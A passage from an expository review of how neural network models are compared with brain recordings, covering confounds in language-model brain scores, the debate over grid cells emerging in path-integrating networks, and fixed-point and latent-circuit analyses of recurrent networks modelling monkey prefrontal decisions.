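|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
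| Static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Which sense each word has in context | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

For GPT-2 XL with random weights, sentence length and position alone accounted for 98.4 and 100 per cent of its score. An untrained network reflects length because its hidden units have positive average activity, so their sum over a sentence grows with the number of words. It reflects position because it adds a fixed list of numbers to each word according to the word's place in the text. The high scores of untrained models are therefore no reason to think that transformers compute as the brain does.

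In the electrode recordings, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 81.6 per cent of the trained model's score. For the stories, GPT-2 XL's score was close to zero, so there was little to explain. Hadidi and colleagues obtained similar results with three other language models. Adding GPT-2 XL to the simple features significantly improved predictions in only about 3.4 per cent of voxels and 4.7 per cent of electrodes.

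Variance partitioning cannot establish that the simple features are the true cause, although the phrase "accounted for" suggests that they are. In the example with sets A and B, the 16 per cent that both sets explain is 80 per cent of A's score and 89 per cent of B's, so either set "accounts for" most of the other. In the electrode data, activity in many electrodes rises from word to word, and earlier work linked this rise to the process of building a sentence's meaning. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that a position feature may predict brain activity well because it tracks that process. Their analysis does show that these recordings cannot be used to distinguish a sophisticated account of language from a trivial one.

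### Larger recordings and the 2026 studies

These data sets are small, and noise in small samples puts models with many features at a disadvantage. Feghhi and colleagues say that the gap between simple and complex features may be much larger in data sets with many hours per person, such as the collection of recorded stories that Antonello and colleagues used. In two of the three listeners in that collection, the number of words per scan gave an average correlation of 0.03, and static features based on which words tend to occur together gave 0.095 and 0.101. LLaMA reached 0.15 and 0.17 in the same people. Word rate cannot explain scores this high, and the meanings of single words may explain much of them, but probably not all. The comparison does not include a position feature.

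Hadidi and colleagues say their criticism does not apply to the whole field. They reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings, and only one had shuffled its data. Studies with longer stories and more data often find that models that predict the next word better have higher brain scores. Antonello and Huth found the same correlation in their own recordings, so the objection that generally useful features explain the correlation still applies.

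Several other studies support the link between language models and brain activity but do not establish why it exists. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations persist when researchers reduce the number of dimensions or change the similarity measure, and that they are specific to models trained on human language. This makes a purely statistical artefact less likely, but the correlations could still reflect the meanings of single words, which these models also learn.

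*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) examines which parts of a model's activity predict brain activity. It replaces the model's hidden activity with features from a sparse autoencoder and adds surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is (usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the word). The model's main, general features predicted brain activity, rather than features peculiar to that model. This agrees with the explanation Antonello and Huth proposed, and it answers the worry that a flexible regression draws its predictions from obscure parts of the network.

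*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tested listeners in Mandarin, English and French. Language models predicted activity in a wide network of regions in all three languages. Across a model's layers, the brain scores followed neither surprisal nor a measure of how strongly each layer compresses information. If the scores came from next-word prediction, one would expect them to follow surprisal. The study concludes that the resemblance between models and brains is more robust than researchers had thought but less informative about shared mechanisms.

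### Brain activity before a word begins

Another argument for next-word prediction is based on timing. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, showed that the vector for a word predicts electrode recordings up to 800 milliseconds before the listener hears that word. The effect was stronger for predictable words. They interpreted these results as a sign that the brain had already activated the coming word. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, made a related argument from fMRI recordings of 304 people.

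But neighbouring words carry information about each other. "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so a regression can use the vector for "Holmes" to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", even if the brain responds only to the word it is hearing. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested this explanation. They first found both effects in magnetic recordings of people listening to stories. They then replaced the brain recordings with things that cannot predict anything:

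- Static vectors for the words in the story. The vector for each word predicted the vectors for earlier words, and did so better when the later word was predictable.
- The sound of the speech, described by its loudness and its energy in eight frequency bands. Word vectors predicted the sound before the word began, again with an advantage for predictable words, although this advantage was missing in one data set with less natural speech.

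Removing every pair of words that occurs more than once did not eliminate the effect. Subtracting the part of each word's vector that the previous word could predict removed the dependence between vectors, but the vectors still predicted the earlier sound. Because listeners' brains respond to sound, the same dependence between vectors and earlier sound must be present in brain recordings.

The experiment shows that this method would give the same result even if the brain made no predictions, though the brain may still make them. Other evidence for prediction includes stronger brain responses to unexpected words, but researchers dispute whether these reflect prediction or the extra effort of fitting a surprising word into the sentence. In the commentary *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) argues that encoding models are correlational and that researchers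 should supplement them with experiments that test causes.

### Writing stories to drive a voxel

Antonello and colleagues had already tried one such experiment, which they call generative causal testing. It turns each voxel's encoding model into a short verbal hypothesis, like the descriptions Lad and colleagues produced for visual neurons, but tests the hypothesis on the person's brain rather than only on a model:

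1. Run the encoding model on a large catalogue of phrases of one to three words, and find those with the highest predicted response.
2. Ask GPT-4 what the top phrases have in common. This yields several candidate explanations, such as "food preparation".
3. Have GPT-4 write new phrases to fit each candidate, and keep the candidate whose phrases produce the highest prediction.
4. Have GPT-4 write a coherent story in which each paragraph is about a different voxel's explanation.
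5. Scan the same person with the new story, and compare the voxel's response to its own paragraph with its average response to all the others.

The researchers chose 17 voxels in each of the three people, favouring those for which the encoding models built on LLaMA and OPT made similar predictions about which phrases would produce the strongest responses. The participants had listened to the original stories but read the new ones on a screen, so a successful explanation had to hold for written as well as spoken language. When one person also heard the stories in a synthetic voice, the effect was slightly weaker but still significant.

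Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own paragraph, compared with about half expected by chance. The increase was significant in each person, but it averaged only 0.198 standard deviations. The researchers estimated that the best possible result for most voxels was between 0.4 and 0.7. In the person with the most data, the paragraph about measurements raised its voxel's response by 0.79 and the one about food preparation by 0.60. The paragraphs about surprise, emotion, and hair and clothing slightly lowered their voxels' responses.

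As with the images synthesised for visual neurons, these results do not depend on whether the brain works like the model. One weakness is that GPT-4 also received some of the top phrases and used them in the paragraphs, so a voxel might respond to those words rather than to the topic. The researchers partly checked this with other voxels that had the same explanation, which also responded, but less strongly (0.14 compared with 0.19).

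### Where the explanations failed

Antonello and colleagues attribute the failures to the encoding models, some of which were wrong about the brain despite good scores on ordinary stories. The written stories were adequate, since their paragraphs matched the explanations and raised the encoding models' predicted responses. Agreement between the LLaMA and OPT versions predicted success much better than those scores did, and it is a useful addition to the brain score because it is easy to check before an experiment.

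Many voxels respond to more than one thing. When the researchers tested two explanations for the same voxel, usually only one worked. An explanation can also correctly predict that a text will activate a voxel but name the wrong category. One voxel's explanation was "birthdays", but the researchers think it more plausible that the voxel responds to something broader, such as social gatherings. Birthday parties are social gatherings, so a paragraph about birthdays cannot show which explanation is right.

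Results for whole regions were mixed. Three areas respond to places: the retrosplenial cortex, the parahippocampal place area and the occipital place area. Paragraphs written to drive any one of them also drove the other two, so the researchers looked for text that would drive only one. In one person, location names drove only the retrosplenial cortex and unappetising foods drove only the parahippocampal place area, but the text for the occipital place area drove all three. In a second person, they found text that drove each area alone. The food result shows a real difference between the areas but does not establish what they are for, because it is implausible that a place area exists to process unappetising food.

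In a search for new regions in the prefrontal cortex, the researchers discarded unstable explanations and then confirmed 47 of 73 small patches in one person but only 21 of 128 in another. Some kinds of patch appeared in similar places in both people, including one kind that responded to descriptions of one person noticing or recognising another.

They also tried to separate five regions of the language network, which some neuroscientists believe all do the same job. They found no text that drove one region while suppressing the others, and took this as strong support for that belief. The result is good evidence only if the method would have found a difference that existed. It may well have missed one, since the same method isolated the occipital place area in one person but not in another.

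## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

Schrimpf and colleagues argued from brain scores that the brain predicts the next word. Neuroscientists who study navigation have also inferred what the brain does from a network's task. Their evidence is more striking because single hidden units in their task-trained networks developed firing patterns like those of grid cells, a well-known type of neuron.

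### Place cells, grid cells and path integration

A place cell, found in the hippocampus, fires when an animal is in one particular location or in a few scattered ones. A grid cell, found in the neighbouring medial entorhinal cortex, fires at many locations that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Researchers usually call the lattice hexagonal, because each location has six equally distant neighbours. Grid cells belong to groups called modules, and all the cells in a module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but shifted relative to one another. A rat has only a few modules, and the spacing increases by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one to the next.

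Most theorists connect grid cells with path integration, tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why modules suit this task. With place cells, the active cell and the next step determine which cell should fire next, but the animal needs a separate cell for every position. Cells with several irregular firing locations can represent more positions through their combinations, but the animal then has to learn what a step does to each combination.

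Modules avoid both problems. Suppose a corridor has 15 positions, one module has three cells that take turns firing, and another has five. A different pair of these eight cells is active at every position. A step to the right always shifts the activity in each module by one cell, wherever the animal is.

### The claim that grid cells emerge from the task

In 2018, Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks to compute their position from their velocity. Some hidden units developed lattice-like activity patterns, though these were often square. Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal patterns the same year and wrote that such patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Edvard Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering grid cells, found it striking that the model "ended up with the grid pattern we know from biology", according to The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence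 Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain*.

In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues later found that the units in Banino and colleagues' network were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Sorscher and colleagues obtained regular hexagonal lattices by preventing negative activity in the hidden units and changing the output the network had to produce. They argued that if grid cells evolved to solve a problem, that problem is probably path integration.

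This inference is persuasive if the training does not contain the lattice in some other form and most networks that learn the task develop it. Otherwise, the lattice may come from the researchers' other choices.

### More than 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested both conditions. They simulated an animal wandering around a square arena 2.2 metres wide and trained each network to compute the animal's position from its starting position and velocities. They varied the type of recurrent network, the nonlinear function, the training method, the output code and the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices.

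They used a grid score to measure how closely a hidden unit resembled a grid cell. A triangular lattice matches itself when rotated by 60 or 120 degrees, but not by 30, 90 or 150. The score is the lower of the correlations at the first two angles minus the highest at the other three. The researchers counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit scored above 0.8.

The researchers trained more than 11,000 networks. Most learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres, but few had even one grid-like unit. The exact proportion means little because it depends on which settings the researchers tried. But they concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before, so the low proportion is still good evidence against the claim that path integration generally produces grid cells.

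The output code made the greatest difference:

| Output code | What the network must report | Lattices |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | Two coordinates | None |
| Polar | A distance and an angle | None |
| Gaussian | The activity of simulated place cells, each with one smooth bump | None |
| Difference of Gaussians | The same, with a ring of inhibition around each bump | Very rare |
| Difference of softmaxes | Nearly the same, with the bump and the ring scaled to balance | Yes, at suitable settings |

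### How the output code favours a lattice

In a difference-of-Gaussians code, the target activity of a simulated place cell at distance d from its centre is

f(d) = αE exp(−d²/2σE²) − αI exp(−d²/2σI²)

Here σE is the width of the central bump, σI is the width of the broader inhibition, and αE and αI are their heights. The difference-of-softmaxes code divides each Gaussian by its total over all the place cells before subtracting.

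The network builds these targets from weighted sums of its hidden units, so the most useful hidden units vary across the floor in the same way as the targets. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, used this idea to explain the lattices. Their argument treats a hidden unit's firing map, g, as a sum of striped patterns with different spacings and directions. During training, the map changes approximately according to

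dg/dt = Σg − λg

where Σ records how similar the targets are at each pair of positions, and λ makes activity decay. The pattern that grows fastest is the one with the most power in the targets. In one dimension, the strength of a striped pattern with spatial frequency k, which is 2π divided by the distance between stripes, is proportional to

αEσE exp(−σE²k²/2) − αIσI exp(−σI²k²/2)

and its power is the square of this. Subtracting the broad Gaussian removes the widely spaced stripes, while the narrow Gaussian contains few finely spaced ones. What remains is a band of intermediate frequencies, with its peak at

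k² = 2 ln(αIσI³/αEσE³) / (σI² − σE²)

Suppose the bump has a width of 12 centimetres and the inhibition a width of 24, scaled so that αEσE = αIσI = 1. The formula then gives these strengths:

| Distance between stripes | Gaussian alone | Difference of Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| No stripes, uniform activity | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 157 cm | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| 78 cm | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 39 cm | 0.16 | 0.16 |

With a plain Gaussian, uniform activity is strongest, so no lattice forms. With the difference of Gaussians, stripes about 78 centimetres apart are strongest.

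Stripes in every direction are equally good, but the hexagonal lattice has an advantage when hidden units cannot have negative activity, because its troughs are shallower. Three sets of stripes at 60 degrees to one another can add up to a hexagonal lattice with peaks of 3 and troughs of only −1.5, while two sets at right angles produce a square lattice with peaks of 2 and troughs of −2.

This calculation does not use velocity. Sorscher and colleagues obtained the same hexagonal lattices from a network that received place-cell activity as input and did no path integration.

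### Spacing, modules and one success in 1,086

Doubling both widths in the example doubles the favoured spacing, from 78 to 157 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues found that grid spacing in trained networks also rose steadily with σE. The spacing therefore follows from a number the researcher chose, and a match with a rat's grid cells would not be a successful prediction.

Almost every network also developed only one module. When the researchers varied σE smoothly to imitate several modules, the ratios between successive grid spacings were closer to 1 than to the 1.4 seen in animals.

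Schaeffer and colleagues then found that a favourable frequency band did not guarantee grids. Earlier papers had described their networks' output as a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, but the code used a difference of softmaxes. Networks trained on the version in the papers developed no grids. Schaeffer and colleagues next did 1,086 runs with other heights, all close to those of the softmax version and within the range where the theory allows lattices. Only one run scored at least as well as networks trained on the softmax version, and two runs with the same settings as that one but different seeds scored poorly.

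This figure applies only to one sweep of difference-of-Gaussians outputs, not to path-integrating networks in general, and the standard for success was high. But all of these runs met the theory's condition, so the theory leaves out something that matters in real training.

Place cells in animals fire in areas of different sizes, and many fire in several separate places. When the researchers gave the simulated place cells this variety and kept the settings that had worked best, the networks tracked position as accurately as before but developed no grid cells.

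### The reply from Sorscher and colleagues

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that hexagonal grid cells "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should". On this view, most of the failures support the 2019 theory, because they occurred outside the conditions it had identified for hexagonal lattices. A large number of failed networks mainly shows that the researchers who trained them tried many unsuitable outputs.

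The 2023 paper strengthens the case by showing that three very different designs, including the one that did no path integration, responded to the same changes in the same way. Broad place cells without inhibition led to square lattices, adding inhibition led to irregular patterns, and also forbidding negative activity led to hexagonal ones. Sorscher and colleagues add that the inhibition is in the inputs to place cells, so it is less of a problem that recorded place cells show no inhibitory ring. They use the place-cell target to find networks that path-integrate, not to model how grid cells develop.

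The trained networks also had properties that nobody had specified. When trained with a small penalty on large weights, they kept tracking position after the researchers removed a wall and the simulated animal walked out of the arena. Their stable activity patterns lay approximately on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A torus is expected if walking far enough in either of two directions returns a module to its starting state. Other researchers have found the same shape in recordings of real grid cells.

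In response to the specific criticisms, the 2022 reply reported that grids appeared reliably when σE was between 11 and 13 centimetres. It also included new code that produced lattices with Gaussian outputs.

### The 2023 answer

In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered that fine-tuning had never been their main complaint. They objected that researchers had chosen an output that favours a lattice and then presented the lattice as a result of path integration. They pointed out that the 2023 *Neuron* paper omits this output from its highlights and summary, although a short note on its first page calls it essential.

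They also ran new tests:

- They repeated the sweep of σE from 8 to 20 centimetres with 4,096 hidden units, as in the reply, instead of 1,024. Grid cells still appeared at some widths and disappeared at others.
- The new code for Gaussian outputs used a more complex network and switched off half of the relevant units at random during training, a technique called dropout. Its lattices were square. They disappeared when the researchers reduced the dropout or changed the learning rate or the training method, while position tracking remained good.
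- Forbidding negative activity produced square lattices alongside the hexagonal ones in the same networks, although the theory says it should favour hexagonal ones.

Much of this evidence is compatible with the reply. Grids can form reliably between 11 and 13 centimetres and still disappear elsewhere in the range from 8 to 20. Both groups also found that path integration alone is not enough to produce grids. Sorscher and colleagues are right that their theory predicted the failures of networks with coordinates as outputs, but their word "precisely" is too strong, because nearly every run in the sweep met the theory's condition and still failed to produce grids.

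These outputs produce lattices with or without path integration, but path integration affects how the lattices line up. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore go too far in the other direction when they write that the outputs produce grid-like units "without regard to path integration". Dorrell and Whittington point out that, without path integration, the lattices fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other, which nobody has observed in animals. Training the network to path-integrate as well gives the lattices a common orientation, as in a real module.

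### Dorrell and Whittington's synthesis

Dorrell and Whittington consider sensitivity to parameters "clearly not fatal", because the brain could simply use the parameters that work. They see the assumed shape of the place cells as a much greater problem for the theory. Recorded place cells fit a plain Gaussian better than a difference of Gaussians, and Dorrell and Whittington know of no evidence for the link between grid and place cells that the theory needs.

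They are right that a narrow range of working settings does not make a model false, but it does weaken the argument from task to function. The task could explain grid cells if nearly all path-integrating networks had them, but when only a few do, the settings explain much of the result. Researchers then need separate evidence that the brain has those settings. The place-cell shape is the setting that lacks this evidence, so the two objections are closely connected.

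Their own account does without that shape. It asks which code is best for an animal with few neurons, no negative firing rates and a limit on total activity. The answer depends on whether the code must support path integration and on how the theory scores its quality:

| Scoring of the position code | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with one location each | One module of grid cells |
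| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregular locations | Several modules of grid cells |

A linear score keeps improving as the code further separates positions that are already easy to tell apart. The nonlinear score gives each pair of positions a penalty of exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the distance between their activity patterns and σ sets how much separation is enough. If σ is 1, increasing D from 0 to 1 lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.61, while increasing it from 3 to 4 lowers it only from 0.011 to 0.0003. The best code therefore mainly separates positions that would otherwise be easy to confuse.

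Several modules separate such positions efficiently, but reading out a position requires a nonlinear step. In the corridor example, each cell fires at several positions, so a decoder for one position must respond only when two particular cells are active together, which a weighted sum alone cannot do.

Schaeffer's group reached a similar view. In another 2023 paper, they trained networks to path-integrate and to spread their activity patterns efficiently, without any place-cell targets, and obtained several modules. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two theories, this one and their own, in which several modules are the best solution rather than an assumption. Both theories use the nonlinear score that Dorrell and Whittington's group proposed, so their agreement is not fully independent.

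The scarcity of neurons matters too, since place cells perform best in all four cases when neurons are plentiful. The two theories also omit conjunctive cells, which fire on a lattice but only when the animal faces a particular direction.

### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife published Dorrell and Whittington's paper with three reviews. All three reviewers thought the paper overstated the experimental evidence that grid cells serve path integration. In the most precise experiment, researchers removed a type of glutamate receptor in and around the entorhinal cortex of mice. This disrupted grid cells, left other spatial cells intact and impaired path integration. One reviewer said that path integration is hard to isolate in rodents and that the results have other interpretations. Dorrell and Whittington agreed that they had overstated the case, but still think that the experiments,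 theories and circuit models together point to path integration.

Another objection applies to most of this literature. One reviewer argued that researchers had used the same networks both to show what grid cells are for and to find the settings that produce them. Adjusting the settings until grid cells appear biases the test in favour of the proposed function. Dorrell and Whittington rejected the distinction between these two uses, arguing that almost every theory has parameters and that a narrow range only limits where the theory applies. This is a reasonable defence of a theory as a description, but it doesn't answer the reviewer's point about function, because a different task with equally well-chosen settings might also produce grid cells.

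*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) comes close to such a case. It describes a recurrent network that learns to predict its next sensory observation from distorted earlier observations and signals about its own movement. Both grid and place cells develop in its hidden layers, so nobody has to assume a shape for the place cells. The network may still path-integrate, since it receives movement signals, but it is trained to predict what the animal will sense.

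The reviewers also questioned how well the theories describe real grid cells. Cells in one module differ slightly in spacing and orientation, and a cell's firing rate varies from one location to another. These differences might carry information about local surroundings that a perfectly regular module would lack. The trained networks of Sorscher and colleagues match real cells better in this respect than the idealised theories do, because their lattices show roughly similar variation.

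Grid cells may also have more than one function. *Brain “GPS” cells determine where to go in rats*, a news item from the European Animal Research Association, describes an experiment by the Mosers' group in which rats chased moving food. When the food moved behind a rat, opposite to the rat's direction of movement, the grid cells' activity followed the food. The researchers concluded that the cells direct attention to a target. Dorrell and Whittington suggest that the brain may reuse one mechanism for several purposes. If so, the finding would not contradict their theory, but the structure of grid cells would not reveal everything they do.

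### Which inferences survive

A network with grid-like units shows that its task, output code and constraints are together sufficient to produce them. This result is useful if the researchers report the whole combination. It does not show that path integration alone is sufficient, or that anyone could have predicted grid cells from the task before physiologists discovered them.

Comparisons between networks support more specific conclusions. If the lattices line up when researchers add only a path-integration requirement, that requirement probably caused the alignment. This makes path integration a good explanation of why cells in a module share an orientation, at least in models of this kind. The comparison between linear and nonlinear scores similarly supports an explanation of why there are several modules. Animal experiments are needed to determine whether these explanations also apply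 to the brain.

The existence of grid cells is not enough to establish their function. Schaeffer and colleagues note that several goals can have the same best solution, and that one goal can have several solutions. Sorscher and colleagues accept the first point, writing that the existence of grid cells does not by itself imply path integration.

A good fit to recordings is not enough to show that a network navigates the way the brain does. Sorscher and colleagues used their network's units to predict the firing maps of 778 entorhinal neurons, and the predictions were almost as good as those made from another rat's neurons. Random maps with the same average and the same correlations between positions did about equally well, although they came from no network and could not navigate.

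Even a unit that looks like a grid cell may have a different function. When Sorscher and colleagues removed the most grid-like units from their network, its position estimates became much worse, while removing the least grid-like units had little effect. However, they left the output weights unchanged, so removing the units may have damaged the readout rather than path integration. Dorrell and Whittington describe later studies in which similar networks could path-integrate without their grid cells. Units that fire in parallel bands performed the path integration, each tracking movement along one direction, and the networks built their grid cells from these units.

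The brain seems to use another method, which theorists had built into models by hand. In these models, a conjunctive cell receives input from a grid cell and, when the animal moves in the conjunctive cell's preferred direction, excites another grid cell whose lattice is shifted in that direction. Researchers have since estimated the connections between real grid and conjunctive cells from the timing of their spikes, and found the shifted pattern that the models require.

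## Recurrent networks that model decisions

Physiologists can recognise a grid cell from its firing map alone. Most neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which helps to control flexible behaviour, are harder to classify because they respond to several aspects of a task at once. Researchers who study decisions therefore treat the activity of all the recorded neurons as a single state that changes over time, and compare its path with that of a recurrent network's activity.

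### Judging motion or colour

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two macaque monkeys to watch a patch of red and green moving dots for 750 milliseconds. A cue indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The same dots could therefore require opposite answers. The researchers varied the strength of the motion and colour signals, and the monkeys' choices depended strongly on the relevant signal and only weakly on the other.

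A common explanation was that the brain filters out the irrelevant signal before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. To test this, the researchers recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 small clusters of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps direct the gaze. They recorded most of these in separate sessions and combined them into one artificial population. They then used regression to find the directions in the population's activity that best tracked the choice, motion, colour and cue.

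As evidence accumulated, activity moved steadily along the choice direction, while motion and colour pushed it sideways. Strong irrelevant motion pushed it further than relevant motion of medium strength, although only the relevant motion had much effect on the choice. This is hard to reconcile with early filtering. The directions barely changed with the cue, which also seemed to rule out the idea that the cortex selects a signal by turning it towards the choice direction. For colour, the evidence came from only one monkey, because the other's responses to colour and choice were too similar to separate.

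Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on the same task. It received noisy motion and colour signals and a cue, and had to output +1 or −1 at the end. Its activity followed paths similar to those in the monkeys, although it was not trained on the recordings. In the monkeys, but not in the network, the sideways push faded before the dots disappeared.

### Fixed-point analysis

To find out how the network selected the right signal, they used a method that Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, had developed for trained recurrent networks. It starts from the fixed points, which are states where activity stops changing, and has three steps:

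1. Hold the weights and inputs constant and search for states x where the squared speed, ‖dx/dt‖², is as close to zero as possible. Researchers usually start from many states that the network visited during the task, as in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019).
2. Linearise the network around each fixed point. For a small displacement δ, this means replacing the full equations with dδ/dt = Mδ, where M is a table of slopes called the Jacobian.
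3. Calculate the eigenvalues of M. Each eigenvalue λ belongs to a direction along which a displacement changes as e^(λt). It dies away if λ is negative, grows if λ is positive and persists if λ is zero. If λ is a complex number, its real part plays this role and the activity also rotates.

A single unit that excites itself shows how this works:

dx/dt = −x + tanh(2x)

In the one-unit network dx/dt = −x + tanh(2x), the first term makes the activity x decay. The second feeds it back with a weight of 2 through tanh, an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1. Activity stops changing where x = tanh(2x), which happens at three points. The slope of the right-hand side is −1 + 2(1 − tanh²(2x)). Because the network has only one unit, this slope is also the eigenvalue.

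| Fixed point | Slope | Effect of a small push |
|---|---|---|
| −0.96 | −0.83 | Activity returns |
| 0 | 1 | Activity moves away |
| 0.96 | −0.83 | Activity returns |

The two stable points are attractors, states to which activity returns after a small disturbance. A slight push away from 0 sends the unit to 0.96 or −0.96, where it stays, and this is a crude form of decision. A simulation would almost never come to rest at 0, but the search can find that point because the speed there is zero. Starting from 0.1, the search ends at 0, while the unit's activity would rise to 0.96.

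An eigenvalue of zero is useful for accumulating evidence. If a unit has a feedback weight of 1, no S-shaped function and an input u, then dx/dt = −x + x + u = u. Its activity x adds up the input over time and holds the total when the input stops. In a large network, a continuous line of resting states like these is called a line attractor.

Linearising around fixed points has limits. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites a theorem that justifies the approximation near a fixed point only if no eigenvalue has a real part of zero, so the theorem does not cover a perfect line attractor. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) notes that researchers choose subjectively how slow a state must be to count as a slow point, and that no linear approximation can describe a region containing several separate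 fixed points. Researchers can check for such problems by comparing the approximation with the full network, as Mante and colleagues did. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) avoids linearising around fixed points. In networks trained on a similar task, it found that the relevant input became better aligned with the recurrent dynamics over time and the irrelevant input less so.

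### The mechanism proposed for the monkey

The fixed points in the network of Mante and colleagues formed two lines along the choice direction, one for each cue. Each line was approximately a line attractor with a stable point at each end, one for each answer. These lines explain how the network accumulates evidence, but not how it ignores irrelevant evidence. A brief pulse of motion initially pushed activity about equally far along the line whether or not motion was relevant. Activity then settled back onto the line, which carried it further in the same direction if motion was relevant and undid the push if it was not.

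Two variables are enough to reproduce this. Let c be the position along the choice line and m the activity in one other direction:

dc/dt = km, dm/dt = −m

Suppose the cue sets k to 1 when motion is relevant and to −1 when colour is relevant. A pulse adds c₀ to c and m₀ to m. As m decays to zero, it moves c by a total of km₀, so the final position is c₀ + km₀. This is the dot product of the pulse i = (c₀, m₀) and the vector s = (1, k), which Mante and colleagues call the selection vector. If a motion pulse is (1, 1) and a colour pulse is (1, −1), the results are:

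| Pulse | Shift along the line at first | Final shift, motion relevant | Final shift, colour relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Colour | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In a trained network, the cue moves the units to a different part of their nonlinear function, where they respond more or less steeply. This changes how the units affect one another without anyone setting k by hand.

The selection vector explains how a signal can be present in the prefrontal cortex without influencing the choice. The evidence that monkeys use it is indirect, because it comes from a network whose activity resembles theirs. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models directly to prefrontal recordings from monkeys. Two mechanisms performed equally well: the cue changed the recurrent dynamics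 in one and slightly changed the inputs in the other. These recordings are therefore not enough to establish that monkeys use the selection vector.

### A small circuit inside the large network

Older, hand-built models of such tasks had a simpler mechanism, in which the cue inhibits the neurons that carry the irrelevant signal. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, argue that trained networks, and probably monkeys, use this one after all. Their method looks for a small circuit whose activity, once mixed together, reproduces the activity of many neurons:

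y = Qx, dx/dt = −x + f(wx + vu)

Here y is the activity of the recorded neurons and x is the activity of a few nodes. The table w contains the connections between nodes, v contains the connections from the task inputs u, and f sets negative values to zero. Each column of Q shows how strongly one node contributes to the activity of each neuron. If a node's column starts with 0.6 and 0.8 and its activity is 2, it contributes 1.2 to the first neuron and 1.6 to the second. The fit adjusts Q, w and v together, and the small circuit must also give the right answers in the task.

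Langdon and Engel first applied the method to a trained network of 50 units. They used eight nodes, one for each cue, direction, colour and choice. The circuit captured 96 per cent of the variance in the network's activity on test data. In the circuit, the motion cue inhibited the colour nodes and the colour cue inhibited the motion nodes.

They tested this account of the network in two further ways. If W is the network's full table of connections, the theory predicts that QᵀWQ approximately equals w. The two tables correlated at 0.89, although the fit had used only the network's activity. They then changed the large network's connections in ways that correspond to weakening single connections in the small circuit. Weakening the inhibition from the motion cue to the colour nodes made colour influence the network's choices when it should have judged motion. Weakening the connection from the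 red node to the choice linked with red made that choice rarer when colour was relevant. The small circuit had predicted both effects, which is strong evidence that it describes this network correctly.

Repeating the fit on 200 networks with different starting weights produced circuits that fell into three clusters. In two of the clusters, the circuits inhibited some sensory nodes more strongly than others. Circuits in all three clusters relied on inhibiting the irrelevant signal.

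### Is the irrelevant signal suppressed in monkeys?

Langdon and Engel then fitted the circuit to the recordings of Mante and colleagues, and found that the irrelevant signal was suppressed there too. Earlier analyses of the same data had found little suppression. For instance, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) reported in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* that the prefrontal cortex represents both relevant and irrelevant sensory information. Langdon and Engel also found much less suppression with their own method when they removed the connections between the nodes, so the result depends on which directions in the population's activity the researcher examines.

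A linear decoder trained on the network's activity could read out motion equally well whether or not motion was relevant. Stimulating the trained network along the decoder's direction barely changed its choices, while equally strong stimulation along the circuit's motion direction clearly shifted them. The motion signal was therefore present even when it was irrelevant, but the rest of the network did not use it in the form the decoder read.

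Nobody has done this experiment in the monkeys, and the evidence for suppression there is weaker. The fitted circuit matched activity well within the directions it used, but those directions contained only 11 per cent of the total variance in one monkey and 7 per cent in the other. Inhibiting the irrelevant nodes may also be the easiest way for a model with eight labelled nodes to perform the task. Langdon and Engel partly addressed this by shuffling the recorded responses among trial types. Circuits fitted to the shuffled data had more varied connections, so the real recordings did constrain the result, but this test compared eight-node circuits only with one another.

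They also found that, on trials where motion and colour indicated different answers, the irrelevant signal was less suppressed when the monkeys made errors, as their account predicts. However, an imperfect selection vector could produce the same pattern, because errors would be more common when the irrelevant signal happened to be strong.

### Rats that differ in how quickly context acts

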